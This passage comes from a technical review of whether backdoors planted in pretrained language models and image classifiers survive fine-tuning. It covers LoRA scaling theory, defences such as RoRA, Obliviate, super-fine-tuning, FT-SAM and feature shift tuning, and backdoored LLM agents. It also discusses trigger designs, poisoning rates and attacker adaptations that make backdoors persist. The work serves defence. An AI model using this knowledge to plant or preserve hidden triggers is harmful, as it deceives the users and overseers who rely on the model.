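Reversing the sign in A1 would also repair the proof, with ρ_bd then set by the strongest backdoor response. Either way, the threshold still rises with σ_pre/σ_Δ and falls as the alignment improves, so the main idea holds. The specific value s\* doesn't hold unless someone has measured the backdoor's strength.

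Even a repaired proposition gives only a sufficient condition. It identifies scales at which the backdoor must fail, but a backdoor could also fail at a much smaller scale, so the proposition can't explain why LoRA normally preserves one. A1 as printed is useful for that question. The update can add at most s σ_Δ to the margin, again leaving out ‖c‖, so the backdoor is certain to work whenever

s < ρ_bd σ_pre / σ_Δ

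In the example, this limit is 10. At a scale of 1 or 2, the backdoor survives no matter how well the update is aligned. Between 10 and 100, whether it survives depends on the alignment and on the backdoor's actual strength.

Luong and Chen acknowledge that their theory is mainly linear, while a real language model has many layers with nonlinear functions between them. They also didn't measure the ρ values, so we can't yet use the formula to predict the scale at which a particular backdoor will fail.

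### Measuring and scaling the updates

Luong and Chen measured spectral norms in BERT and RoBERTa models and found that the norm of LoRA's update was far below that of the pretrained matrix in every layer they examined. They don't report this measurement for full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning's updates are also small by this measure, size alone can't explain why it erases backdoors more effectively.

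Their evidence on direction is weaker. They compared each update's leading singular direction with the 32 leading directions of the pretrained matrix and found low but nonzero similarity, which they take as a sign that the update may overlap with trigger-sensitive directions. But some overlap arises by chance. In 1,024 dimensions, the width of BERT-large, a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.07 with the closest of 32 random directions. They also didn't establish which directions respond to the trigger.

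They suggest that LoRA learns so little about the clean task because the poisoned model can already do much of it. A BERT poisoned on film reviews classified 86% of customer reviews correctly before any tuning. This explanation doesn't fit LLaMA, which got only 51% of the SST-2 reviews right before tuning and about 95% after LoRA. The update must have made a large difference there, yet the ASR stayed at 100%. LLaMA may have been giving nearly every review the same label and needed only a small correction, but the accuracy figures aren't enough to tell.

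In the LLaMA experiment described earlier, the most direct test of how update size affects the backdoor, Luong and Chen multiplied the finished update by larger and larger values of s. The ASR fell sharply past a certain scale rather than declining steadily, and by s = 128 clean accuracy had fallen too. This drop fits the theory, but any model in which two effects compete to determine the label would show something similar. A stricter test would use measured values of σ and ρ to predict the scale at which the ASR falls.

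A user can't get the same result by choosing a large α, because B and A adapt to the scale during training. When Luong and Chen trained their modified LoRA on RoBERTa with different values of α, the ASR was around 10% or lower for α between 16 and 64 but 69.2% at α = 128.

### PiSSA, DoRA and OLoRA

Luong and Chen tested three LoRA variants. PiSSA starts A and B from the strongest singular directions of the pretrained matrix and freezes the rest, so training acts directly on those directions. OLoRA starts from orthonormal directions, which are perpendicular and of equal length. DoRA separates each weight vector's length from its direction and trains both.

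On SST-2, all three weakened the "mn" trigger in BERT and RoBERTa, with ASRs from 35% to 85%. None weakened the sentence trigger by much, and ASRs stayed at 97% or higher across the three models. The type of trigger should matter less if working on the strongest directions, as PiSSA does, were enough to remove a backdoor. A sentence may give the model several separate cues, so disrupting one could leave others intact, but nobody has tested this here.

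### RoRA and its ablation

Luong and Chen built Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation (RoRA) on their theory. It makes three changes to LoRA:

- During training, it randomly masks part of the pretrained weights' contribution (dropout, usually at a rate of 10%), so that the update has to learn more of the clean task itself. This should raise ρ_cl.
- It adds a penalty, λ(‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖²), where U and V hold singular vectors of the pretrained matrix. This pushes the update away from directions the pretrained matrix already uses and should lower ρ_tr.
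- After training, it sets s = σ_pre/σ_Δ separately in each of the top three layers, which makes the update as strong as the pretrained matrix by spectral norm.

The penalty works as described only if U and V hold just the leading singular vectors, and Luong and Chen don't specify whether they do. If U and V hold all the singular vectors of a square matrix, then ‖UᵀB‖ = ‖B‖ and ‖AV‖ = ‖A‖, so the penalty is ordinary weight decay and favours no direction over another.

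The rescaling rule agrees with the corrected threshold when ρ_eff is 1. Luong and Chen argue that their regularisation brings ρ_eff close to 1, but that would require clean inputs to line up almost perfectly with the update's strongest direction. With the earlier example's ρ_eff of 0.2, the rule would set s to 20, well below the corrected threshold of 100.

RoRA nevertheless worked well in most of their tests. The table gives the ASR (%) on SST-2 with each change alone and with all three.

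| Model and trigger | Plain LoRA | Dropout only | Penalty only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, "mn" | 99.74 | 10.34 | 13.42 | 6.49 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 87.09 | 65.68 | 93.84 | 17.05 |
| LLaMA, "mn" | 100 | 22.99 | 77.45 | 2.31 |
| LLaMA, sentence | 100 | 12.76 | 98.35 | 11.88 |

Clean accuracy stayed within about one point of plain LoRA's in every case. Dropout provided most of the protection against the backdoors, and for LLaMA with the sentence trigger the other two changes added almost nothing. The penalty alone had almost no effect against the sentence trigger.

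The ablation doesn't test rescaling alone, or dropout and the penalty without rescaling, so it can't show how much the larger scale contributed, although scale is central to the theory. The table does show that a low-rank update can suppress these backdoors. RoRA kept the rank at 8 for RoBERTa and 16 for LLaMA, so plain LoRA's rank was not what prevented forgetting.

Luong and Chen varied the rank only for RoRA. The ASR stayed low at the usual ranks and rose slightly at rank 64, the opposite of what the parameter-count explanation predicts. But they held α at 16, so the training scale fell from 2 at rank 8 to 0.25 at rank 64, and the rise in ASR could come from the smaller scale. Varying the rank of plain LoRA at a fixed scale would address the dispute more directly.

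RoRA does not always remove the backdoor. On CoLA, a grammar test, the sentence trigger still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 60.06% in BERT and 74.90% in RoBERTa. Results were also uneven when RoRA's changes were added to LoRA variants. For LLaMA with the sentence trigger on customer reviews, the ASR was 94.39% with PiSSA and 89.19% with DoRA, compared with 10.19% with ordinary LoRA. These figures are the best of several runs, so a typical user might get worse results.

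### Enlarging the trained weights

*Obliviate* provides a cleaner test of size, because Kim and colleagues enlarged the trained weights without also applying dropout. They added two terms to the usual training loss:

L = L_task + λ_amp L_amp + λ_reg L_reg

L_amp is minus the sum of the norms of the trained weights, so lowering it makes those weights larger. L_reg is the sum of the norms of the attention scores that feed the vector used for classification. Lowering it discourages the model from concentrating on a few words, as a backdoored model concentrates on its trigger.

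Without this defence, the trained layers' norms stayed far below those of the frozen layers throughout training. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the usual practice of starting the added weights at or near zero. With the defence, the attack success rate (ASR) fell as the norms grew. For RoBERTa with LoRA on SST-2, the ASR of the task-agnostic backdoors POR and NeuBA fell from 100% to about 9%, and clean accuracy fell by about two points. An attack counted as successful if any of six triggers worked.

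They also tested each term separately on backdoors aimed specifically at sentiment classification. The table gives the ASR for RoBERTa with LoRA, in per cent.

| Training | Word trigger | Grammatical trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 100 | 94.19 | 100 |
| Attention term only | 5.88 | 56.14 | 99.12 |
| Larger weights only | 7.38 | 34.76 | 26.32 |
| Both | 2.76 | 34.00 | 22.37 |

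Enlarging the weights with rank unchanged lowered the ASR substantially for all three triggers. This supports the size explanation better than the RoRA ablation does. Clean accuracy fell by 1.3 to 3.6 points. Some of the remaining ASR for the grammatical and style triggers may be ordinary misclassification.

The attention term was just as effective against the word trigger, even though it doesn't encourage larger weights. This result casts doubt on Luong and Chen's conclusion that spectral strength is necessary for suppressing a backdoor. Training can also weaken the trigger's influence on the output, here by reducing the attention the trigger receives.

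With the amplification term, a larger norm always lowers the loss, so amplification has no natural stopping point. Kim and colleagues limit it by training for a fixed number of epochs and choosing the largest λ values that lower validation accuracy by no more than two points. They warn that too much amplification damages the model, much as the scale of 128 did in LLaMA.

The threshold implies that an attacker could respond by enlarging the pretrained weights, which raises σ_pre. Kim and colleagues tried this on POR, along with a change that spread attention on triggered inputs more evenly. With the defence, the ASR after LoRA was 10.62%, barely above the original attack's 9.04%. Without the defence, the modified attack reached only 66.33%, against 100% for the original. The modifications seem to have weakened the backdoor, so the experiment isn't a fair test of whether larger pretrained weights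 help an attacker.

Li, Liu and colleagues reran the defence for their survey and found it much less reliable with LoRA, so a user shouldn't rely on larger weights alone.

### Rank and persistence in federated learning

Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre (2025), in *Watch Out for the Lifespan*, varied the rank of a LoRA-style method, though for a different kind of backdoor. They studied federated learning, in which many participants, or clients, train copies of a model on their own data and a central server averages their changes. They asked how long a backdoor planted by malicious clients lasts after those clients leave.

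The model was an image classifier with 85.9 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted to satellite photographs (EuroSat). In each of 1,500 rounds, the server chose ten of 100 clients to train. Five clients were malicious. They put a small red patch on a quarter of their images and gave those images the target label. The experimenters trained either every weight or only LoRA matrices of rank 32, 8 or 2, initialized with PiSSA. They measured how many rounds the attack success rate stayed above 60%. The table gives the results when the attackers took part for 200 rounds.

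| Dataset | Every weight | Rank 32 | Rank 8 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSat | 330 | 767 | 960 | over 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 200 | 203 | 230 |
| German traffic signs | 365 | 699 | 887 | 986 |

On all three datasets, the backdoor lasted longer at lower ranks and disappeared soonest when training changed every weight. The differences between ranks are small on CIFAR-10. It is unclear when the count of rounds starts, since 90 rounds is shorter than the attack itself. The order within a row is therefore more informative than the exact numbers.

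Which rank kept the backdoor longest depended on how much time the attackers had. When they took part for only 30 rounds, the attack success rate (ASR) at the end of the attack was 92% at rank 32, 87% at rank 8 and 83% at rank 2, and the backdoors at lower ranks then faded sooner. With the A3FL attack, which keeps adjusting the trigger, the ASR stayed above 60% for 400 rounds at rank 32 but only 90 rounds at rank 8. A low rank slows the learning of the backdoor, so a short attack ends before the model has fully learned it. With two malicious clients instead of five, the backdoor at rank 2 took 186 of the 200 rounds to reach an ASR of 95%, and it then lasted about as long (589 rounds) as at rank 32 (577 rounds).

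Vuillod and colleagues attribute the longer persistence to smaller weight changes. After round 500, the typical change over 50 rounds was about 50 times smaller at rank 2 than when every weight was trainable. Consistent with their explanation, ASR fell faster when the changes were larger. However, the paper doesn't state whether this measure includes frozen weights. Only about 81,000 parameters were trainable at rank 2, so averaging in the frozen ones would by itself make the measured change about 30 times smaller.

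The study also supports the parameter-count explanation. Applying LoRA to more of the network's layers, which made about six times as many parameters trainable, removed the backdoor sooner and made the model behave more like a fully fine-tuned one. But rank, parameter count and the size of the weight changes all varied together, so it is unclear from these experiments which one matters.

In these experiments, the malicious clients wrote their backdoor into the matrices that all clients kept training, whereas an inherited backdoor sits in the frozen weights. Vuillod and colleagues propose resetting 1% of the columns of A and 1% of the rows of B to their starting values every five rounds. At rank 2, this removed the backdoor within a few hundred rounds and changed accuracy by less than half a point. It wouldn't help against an inherited backdoor, because the starting values reproduce the poisoned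 model.

### When low rank protects the user

Low-rank adaptation's reputation as a defence against backdoors seems to contradict the points above, but it comes from backdoors injected during fine-tuning, which have to be learned from the poisoned data and stored in A and B.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports a 2026 example in which a rank-8 adapter only partly learned a backdoor, and the trigger worked 52% of the time. That many poisoned examples were enough to plant a reliable backdoor at rank 16. The lower rank didn't hurt the adapter's performance on its ordinary task. Choosing a lower rank protects a user who trains on data that someone else may have tampered with, but not one who downloads a finished adapter, because the attacker chose its rank.

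A low rank may also only delay the learning of a backdoor. In the federated experiments, the backdoor still reached an attack success rate of 95% at rank 2, but it took 53 rounds instead of 30 at rank 32. Vuillod and colleagues also describe an earlier defence for language models. Ordinary LoRA, applied to each layer separately, didn't stop the model from learning a backdoor, so the designers had to join all the model's matrices into one and apply a single low-rank update to it.

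When the backdoor is inherited, a low rank limits the effect of the user's clean examples instead, so lowering the rank to guard against tampered data may make the backdoor harder to remove. Checking the adapter afterwards wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because an adapter trained on clean data contains no planted rule, even if the model under it is poisoned. Such checks have worked on adapters that were themselves poisoned. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that simple measures of the size of an adapter's weights separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly, though at ranks 8 and 32 the test had only three of each.

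## Learning rate, epochs and dataset size in full fine-tuning

In the five-way comparison by Zhao and colleagues, full fine-tuning left attack success rates (ASRs) between 9% and almost 100%. Some of that spread probably comes from settings the user chooses: the learning rate (which scales each training step), the number of epochs (passes through the training data) and the amount of clean data. The main controlled tests of these settings date from 2021 to 2024 and used small image classifiers or BERT, so their learning rates are a poor guide for large language models.

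### Why clean training erases a backdoor at all

Clean data contain no triggers, so fine-tuning on them does not train against the backdoor directly. The model forgets the backdoor because the weights that encode it also process clean inputs, and training changes these weights to improve the answers on those inputs.

The amount of forgetting should then depend on how far the weights move. In plain gradient descent, each step moves them by the learning rate η times the gradient g of the clean loss, so after T steps

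‖θ_T − θ_0‖ ≤ η_1‖g_1‖ + η_2‖g_2‖ + … + η_T‖g_T‖

Raising the learning rate or taking more steps can move the weights further from their poisoned starting point. The distance also depends on the gradients, which are larger when the model fits the user's data badly. A poisoned model that already classifies the clean data well has tiny gradients, so it may end up close to where it started even after many steps. Gradients are larger when the model has a new, randomly initialized classifier for a new task.

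Weight decay also shrinks weights that clean inputs never use. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues used a decay of 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each step over into the next. With those settings, 250 steps would shrink an unused weight by about 1% at a learning rate of 0.01 and by almost half at 0.5.

Whether a backdoor survives also depends on which layers fine-tuning changes. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* found that fine-tuning BERT changes the top layers a lot and the first layers very little. The researchers planted a backdoor in every layer, fine-tuned the model on clean data and read a prediction from each layer's output. The trigger still flipped the predictions from the lower layers, and its effect faded only in the top few.

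Ordinary poisoning puts the backdoor mostly in those top layers, because the attacker computes the loss from the last layer's output. When the researchers used Kurita and colleagues' method instead, the trigger barely changed the lower layers' summary of the input. Clean fine-tuning therefore disturbs the layers that hold an ordinary backdoor.

### A bound on the number of steps

Li and colleagues worked out how long forgetting takes in a simplified setting. The attacker minimises αL_p + (1 − α)L_b, where α is the share of poisoned data, L_p is the loss on poisoned data and L_b the loss on clean data. Both losses are strongly convex, which means they are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The constants σ_p and σ_b are lower limits on how sharply the two bowls curve, and γ_p is an upper limit for the poisoned one. The user then fine-tunes on clean data from the original distribution,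 with a learning rate of 1/(σ_b t) at step t. According to the theorem, the weights come within a distance ε of the clean optimum after

T = αγ_p / (ε(ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b))

steps. With α = 0.1, γ_p = 1, σ_p = σ_b = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this gives 0.1 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 100 steps. Doubling α to 0.2 doubles the number to 200. Heavier poisoning pulls the attacker's optimum further from the clean one, so the user has further to go.

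The learning rate in this example starts at 10 and falls to 0.1 by step 100. Li and colleagues show that this schedule converges fastest in their setting, which is the theoretical reason to start with large steps and finish with small ones.

The example illustrates the formula but violates an assumption of the proof, which is that the poisoned weights start further than (γ_b/σ_b)² from the clean optimum. Here γ_b is the upper limit on the clean loss's curvature. It can't be smaller than σ_b, so (γ_b/σ_b)² is at least 1. But in the example with α = 0.1, the poisoned weights are at most 1 from the clean optimum, according to the paper's bound.

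For a model that starts closer than the proof assumes, the same derivation gives (γ_b/σ_b)²/ε steps, which doesn't depend on α. If γ_b were 1, that would be 10,000 steps, however many examples the attacker had poisoned. So even for convex losses, the derivation predicts slower forgetting with heavier poisoning only when the poisoned model starts far from the clean one. It also measures the distance between weights rather than the ASR, and a backdoor could stop working long before the weights come within ε.

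### Heavier poisoning can shorten survival

The losses of real networks aren't convex, and Li and colleagues found experimentally that heavier poisoning could make backdoors survive fewer updates. They used the image classifiers and repeated updates described earlier, with five epochs per update at a learning rate of 0.01. The triggers were a BadNets patch, a faint image blended over the whole picture (Blended), and a slight warping of the picture (WaNet). As the share of poisoned data rose from zero, the backdoors at first survived more updates. Past a certain share they survived fewer, and eventually none, for every trigger on both datasets.

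In the same experiments, backdoors planted during a model's initial training usually outlasted those planted in a later update, and backdoors with more visible triggers outlasted those with fainter ones.

Li and colleagues don't explain the reversal. A likely explanation comes from *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) by Min, Qin and colleagues, who later ran the retuning tests. They poisoned different shares of CIFAR-10, trained a small image classifier on each version, and then fine-tuned each classifier on 1,000 clean images, 2% of the training set. For three of their four attacks, fine-tuning worked when they had poisoned 10% or 20% of the data and failed at 5% or less. For the fourth, it still worked at 5%.

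Retraining only the final linear layer gave the same pattern and brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 5% at high poisoning rates.

The researchers plotted the network's feature vectors for the Blended attack in two dimensions. At a 10% poisoning rate, triggered images formed a separate cluster from clean images of the target class, but at 1% the two groups overlapped. This suggests why retraining the last layer can work. If triggered images are in a region with no clean images, no clean example keeps that region's label fixed, so large training steps can change it. If they overlap with clean images of the target class, the classifier can't relabel them without also misclassifying the clean ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because a two-dimensional plot can distort distances.

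Heavily poisoned models could also resist fine-tuning. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with the Blended trigger, then fine-tuned on 2,500 clean images for 100 epochs, which lowered the ASR only from 97.7% to 82.2%. Sha and colleagues used the same trigger and poisoning rate but fine-tuned on a clean copy of the whole training set, and the ASR was still 97.8% after 100 epochs.

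The learning rate may account for part of the disagreement. Sha and colleagues kept the low rate of the original training, Zhu and colleagues used 0.01, and Min and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. But Zhu and Min both tested 0.01, so other differences, such as the network or how the attacker trained it, probably matter too.

### Raising the learning rate

Li and colleagues varied the learning rate of their updates from 0.005 to 0.5. They counted a backdoor as surviving if its ASR stayed above 50%, and at a learning rate of 0.5 none survived a single update. This rate also reduced accuracy, which after 15 updates was 91% instead of 99% on handwritten digits and 60% instead of 92% on CIFAR-10.

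A schedule that raises the learning rate and then lowers it avoids most of that loss. The tested version, called slanted triangular learning rates, raises the rate linearly from 0 to 0.5 and then lowers it back to 0. In most cases this also removed the backdoor in one update, and accuracy after 15 updates was 99% on digits and 91% on CIFAR-10. The large steps in the middle seem to erase the backdoor, and the small ones at the end seem to restore the fit to clean data.

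Training for longer at a low learning rate did much less to remove backdoors. When Li and colleagues raised the number of epochs per update from 5 to 20, which quadrupled the computation, backdoor survival fell in most cases, but only slightly. They suspect that the weights were stuck in a local minimum of the loss, which small steps can't leave.

The 2021 layerwise-poisoning paper planted backdoors in BERT with two older methods, BadNets-style poisoning and Kurita and colleagues' method, using a learning rate of 0.00002. It then fine-tuned the models on clean SST-2 reviews at different rates. Both backdoors worked well at 0.00002, began to fade at 0.00005 and had label flip rates below 50% at 0.00007. People usually fine-tune BERT at rates between 0.00002 and 0.00005, so a rate at the top of the usual range weakens these attacks.

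At a learning rate of 0.0001, the highest at which BERT still learned the task properly, the label flip rates were 12.0% and 18.0%. Correcting for the 8.9% flip rate of a never-poisoned model gives about 3% and 10%. Accuracy was 90.4% and 91.0%, compared with 92.5% for the never-poisoned model.

The curve differs between tasks even on the same model. In spam detection, when the attacker had poisoned the model with the same dataset the user later trained on, the two backdoors had label flip rates of 82% and 85% on Lingspam but only 34% and 20% on Enron at a learning rate of 0.00005. Lingspam has far fewer emails, so the three epochs of training made fewer updates, which may explain part of the gap.

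### Super-fine-tuning

Sha and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers that they fine-tuned on the task the attacker had poisoned. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the backdoors remained strong for 100 epochs. At 0.001, they faded gradually. At 0.1, they disappeared within one epoch, but accuracy on clean images also fell.

Super-fine-tuning, a remedy for backdoors, repeatedly raises the learning rate from 0.0003 to a peak and lowers it again. The peak is 0.1 for the first ten epochs and 0.001 afterwards. Against the Blended trigger on CIFAR-10, super-fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.7% to 8.2% with a clean accuracy of 93.7%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning left the ASR at 97.8%.

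They also tested a case closer to fine-tuning a downloaded model. They poisoned a classifier during training on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, then replaced its output layer and fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10. With a BadNets trigger, the ASR fell from 94.5% to 37.8% in the first epoch of ordinary fine-tuning and to about 20% after 20 epochs. It had not fallen further after 100 epochs, when it was 22.1%. Super-fine-tuning reduced it to 9.6% in three epochs, about the same as random guessing among ten classes.

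Ordinary fine-tuning probably did better here than on the poisoned task itself because the gradients were larger at first. The new output layer and new images make the clean loss large, so the weights move a long way in the first epoch. Once the model fits the new task, the gradients shrink and the model stops forgetting the backdoor.

A low ASR after super-fine-tuning doesn't mean the backdoor is gone. Sha and colleagues retrained a cleaned CIFAR-10 model on data in which 10% of the images carried the original BadNets trigger, and the backdoor returned to nearly full strength within two epochs, compared with seven for a model that had never been poisoned. The other defences they tested also left models that relearned the backdoor easily.

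### Why fine-tuning can stay near the poisoned weights

Zhu and colleagues examined the classifier in which the Blended trigger still had an ASR of 82.2%. The weights of most of the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer had barely changed in size. The gradients at the start of fine-tuning were very small, as expected for a model that already fitted the clean images. Neurons that reacted strongly to the trigger had gradients no larger than the rest, so fine-tuning didn't change them more than the others.

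The neurons that reacted most to the trigger also tended to have the largest weights. The defence that Zhu and colleagues built on this, FT-SAM, fine-tunes with sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, the method finds the small change ε to the weights w that raises the clean loss L the most, computes the gradient at w + ε, and applies the resulting update to w:

minimise over w the largest value of L(w + ε), subject to ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ

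T is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights, and ρ limits the size of the change ε. To a first approximation, the solution is ε = ρT²∇L / ‖T∇L‖, so ε grows with the square of a weight. If weights of 2 and 0.2 have the same gradient, the change to the first is 100 times as large as the change to the second. FT-SAM therefore disturbs large weights most, which the backdoor tends to use.

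After fine-tuning on 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, the average attack success rate (ASR) across ten attacks was 38.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.5% with FT-SAM, and clean accuracy was about 92% with both. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the average ASR was 41.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.2% with FT-SAM, but clean accuracy was lower with FT-SAM (52.2%) than with ordinary fine-tuning (55.8%).

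Larger weight changes don't always weaken the backdoor, though. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) first train a backdoored model to misclassify clean images. The neurons that change most are mostly those that carry the backdoor. The researchers then set many of those neurons' weights to zero in the original model and fine-tune it to recover the lost accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning at this stage partly restores the backdoor, perhaps because the easiest way to recover accuracy is to rebuild something like the old weights.

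They therefore add a penalty on the size of the gradient, λ‖∇L‖, to the loss. FT-SAM is closely related because its inner step, to a first approximation, adds ρ‖T∇L‖ to the loss. Both methods steer training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the clean loss.

Min and colleagues worked on the final linear layer instead. They compared several ways of training on clean images when the attacker had poisoned only 1% or 0.5% of the data. The table gives average percentages over four attacks at both poisoning rates.

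| What the user trains | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.68 | 89.94 |
| The linear layer only | 94.35 | 90.91 |
| Every weight | 92.61 | 74.36 |
| Every weight, after resetting the linear layer to random values | 93.64 | 52.60 |
| Everything except the linear layer, which stays at random values | 91.81 | 15.11 |

As long as the poisoned linear layer changes little, the features before it can also change little and still give correct answers. A random, frozen linear layer forces the features to change until they fit it, which breaks up the overlap in feature space between triggered images and clean images of the target class.

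Someone who adapts a pretrained model to a new task always starts with a new classifier, so the fourth row is closest to their case. ASR after this reset varies widely between settings, averaging 67.0% on German traffic signs but 1.9% on Tiny ImageNet, where the network already had clean pretraining.

Feature shift tuning (FST), the defence that Min and colleagues propose, resets the linear layer and trains every weight to minimise

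L + α⟨w, w_ori⟩, with ‖w‖ fixed

Here w is the new linear layer, w_ori is the poisoned one and α is the strength of the penalty. The inner product ⟨w, w_ori⟩ is large when the two layers point the same way, so the penalty pushes w away from w_ori, which forces the features to change too. Fixing the length of w stops the penalty from falling without limit as w grows in the opposite direction.

Ten epochs of feature shift tuning (FST) on CIFAR-10 reduced the average attack success rate to 0.5% and lowered clean accuracy by one point. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by more than five points. FST failed on a network whose classifier has several linear layers until the researchers applied it to all of them.

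### How much clean data it takes

Zhu and colleagues note that BackdoorBench, a public benchmark of attacks and defences, had shown ordinary fine-tuning to be unreliable against stronger attacks. They then varied the number of clean images. The table gives the ASR in per cent for seven of their ten attacks on CIFAR-10, before and after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Attack | Before | 5,000 images | 2,500 images | 500 images |
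|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch, one target class | 93.79 | 1.17 | 1.70 | 6.14 |
| WaNet, slight warping | 98.90 | 1.50 | 1.26 | 9.79 |
| Input-aware, a different pattern for each image | 98.35 | 10.44 | 65.85 | 69.51 |
| LF, a pattern hidden in low frequencies | 99.06 | 69.22 | 93.89 | 98.87 |
| SSBA, a faint pattern specific to each image | 97.07 | 65.32 | 90.04 | 94.87 |
| Blended | 97.71 | 77.20 | 82.22 | 87.98 |
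| Trojan, a pattern that excites chosen neurons | 99.99 | 99.61 | 35.50 | 99.70 |

The average ASR over all ten attacks was 33% with 5,000 images, 39% with 2,500 and 48% with 500. More data helped, but the type of attack mattered more. Even 500 images nearly removed the BadNets backdoor, while 5,000 left Blended, LF and SSBA mostly working. In the Trojan row, fine-tuning worked against the backdoor with 2,500 images but not with 5,000. There is no obvious reason for this, so chance may have a large effect on single results.

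Much of the effect of dataset size may come from the number of updates. Zhu and colleagues trained for 100 epochs in batches of 256, so 5,000 images gave about 2,000 updates and 500 images only about 200. A fairer test would keep the number of updates equal.

The results for super-fine-tuning also suggest that a higher peak learning rate can make up for less data. With 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images and a peak rate of 0.1, the Blended backdoor still had an ASR of 98.8%. Raising the peak to 0.3 reduced it to 0.4%. The same change on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%, so Sha and colleagues recommend the higher peak only for users who are short of data.

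Methods that push the weights away from the poisoned solution need far less data. FT-SAM had an ASR below 5% for all ten attacks at all three sizes. FST brought the overall ASR below 2% with 50 clean images, five per class. But the backdoors came back quickly after both methods in the retuning test described earlier.

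## Differences between the poisoning data and the fine-tuning data

How far clean training moves the weights depends on how badly the poisoned model fits the user's data, so the kind of data should matter as well as the amount. The poisoning data and the fine-tuning data nearly always differ, because attackers seldom have the user's exact dataset. Experiments on gradually changing images support the idea that the model forgets the backdoor faster the more the two differ, but several results from models moved to a new task don't.

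### Three kinds of mismatch

The texts or images can change while the task and its labels stay the same. For example, an attacker might poison a model on long IMDb reviews, and the user might then fine-tune it on the short sentences of SST-2. The labels can change while the inputs come from a similar domain, as when Gu and colleagues moved a detector from American to Swedish traffic signs. The task itself can also change, for example from classifying reviews to judging grammar or writing code.

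*The Ripple Effect* (2025) studies what backdoors do in unrelated downstream tasks and treats the traffic-sign case as a separate problem. In the traffic-sign case, the user's task resembles the attacker's, and the attacker wants the same misclassification as before. In an unrelated task, the attacker's target label may not exist.

A low attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning may only mean that the trigger never worked well on the user's kind of input. The ASR before fine-tuning is therefore a fair baseline only if researchers measured it on the user's test inputs.

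### Drifting images

In their experiment with repeated updates, Li and colleagues also varied how much the images changed at each step, by altering the angle of the digits and the hue, brightness or saturation of the photographs. The larger the change, the fewer updates the backdoors survived.

Their explanation is that a model has to learn more new features when its data change more, which speeds up forgetting. They cite earlier research on ordinary tasks, which found that models forget an old task faster when the new one differs more from it. The changes in the data were large enough to matter, since accuracy without updates fell from 99% to 46% after 15 rotations of the digits and from 92% to 74% after 15 shifts in hue.

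Their theory doesn't cover this result. They prove that the old optimum's loss on the new data is at least as high as the new optimum's, which is true by the definition of a minimum. This gives a reason for the weights to move during training, but it doesn't show that the movement damages the backdoor. Their theorem on forgetting assumes no drift, and they leave the case with drift to future work.

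Some of the decline may also have a cause other than forgetting. At the default step of 4°, the digits have turned by 56° after 14 updates. The main text doesn't specify whether the trigger was added to the images before or after the rotation. If it was added before, a corner patch would have turned with the digit, producing a trigger the model had never learned. Testing the poisoned model on the same rotated images, without any updates, would show whether rotation alone causes some of the decline.

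### The user's own data against a proxy

In the five-way comparison, Zhao and colleagues planted each backdoor twice, once using the user's dataset and once using a proxy. For example, after LoRA fine-tuning on SST-2, LLaMA's average ASR was 99.52% with the user's dataset and 90.28% with IMDb as the proxy. They conclude that fine-tuning is less likely to overwrite the poisoning when there is no shift between the poisoning and fine-tuning data.

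That example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the whole gap comes from the grammatical trigger, whose ASR fell from 98.57% to 70.85%. The word and sentence triggers had an ASR of 100% in both cases. Full fine-tuning is a better test because it leaves more room for differences. The table shows the ASR (%) after full fine-tuning, averaged over BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA. The word and sentence triggers share a column because both insert text.

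| User's dataset | Proxy | Inserted text: user's data → proxy | Grammatical trigger: user's data → proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | IMDb, film reviews | 55 → 36 | 87 → 58 |
| CR, customer reviews | MR, film reviews | 69 → 55 | 95 → 88 |
| CoLA, grammar | SST-2, film reviews | 100 → 99.6 | 88 → 38 |

On the two review datasets, where only the inputs change, poisoning with a proxy dataset weakened the backdoor on average. The ASR was higher with the user's own data than with the proxy in eight of nine settings on SST-2 and seven of nine on CR. Individual results can still go the other way, as for BERT with "mn" on SST-2, where the ASR was 45.80% with the user's data and 77.63% with the proxy.

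The overall pattern likely occurs because, when the poisoning and fine-tuning data come from the same dataset, the user's training set contains examples the model has already learned. The poisoned examples had correct labels, so clean training on that dataset doesn't contradict what the model learned from them, and the updates start small.

A backdoor may not survive fine-tuning even when the poisoning and fine-tuning data match. When the attacker had the user's AG's News dataset, full fine-tuning of BERT reduced the attack success rate to 45.65% for the word trigger and 48.31% for the sentence trigger.

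*Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes poisoned language models that act as agents, using tools or navigating websites. For the website tasks, the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned model on the same source of data that the attack had used, with the malicious examples removed. They considered this a harder test for the backdoor because correct behaviour in a familiar context might override the planted behaviour. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100%. On the tool-use benchmark, where they chose the clean data differently, it stayed above 90%. These results agree with Zhao and colleagues' finding that matched data tend to preserve backdoors, but the attacks also poisoned a large share of the training data, 25% for websites and 50% for tools.

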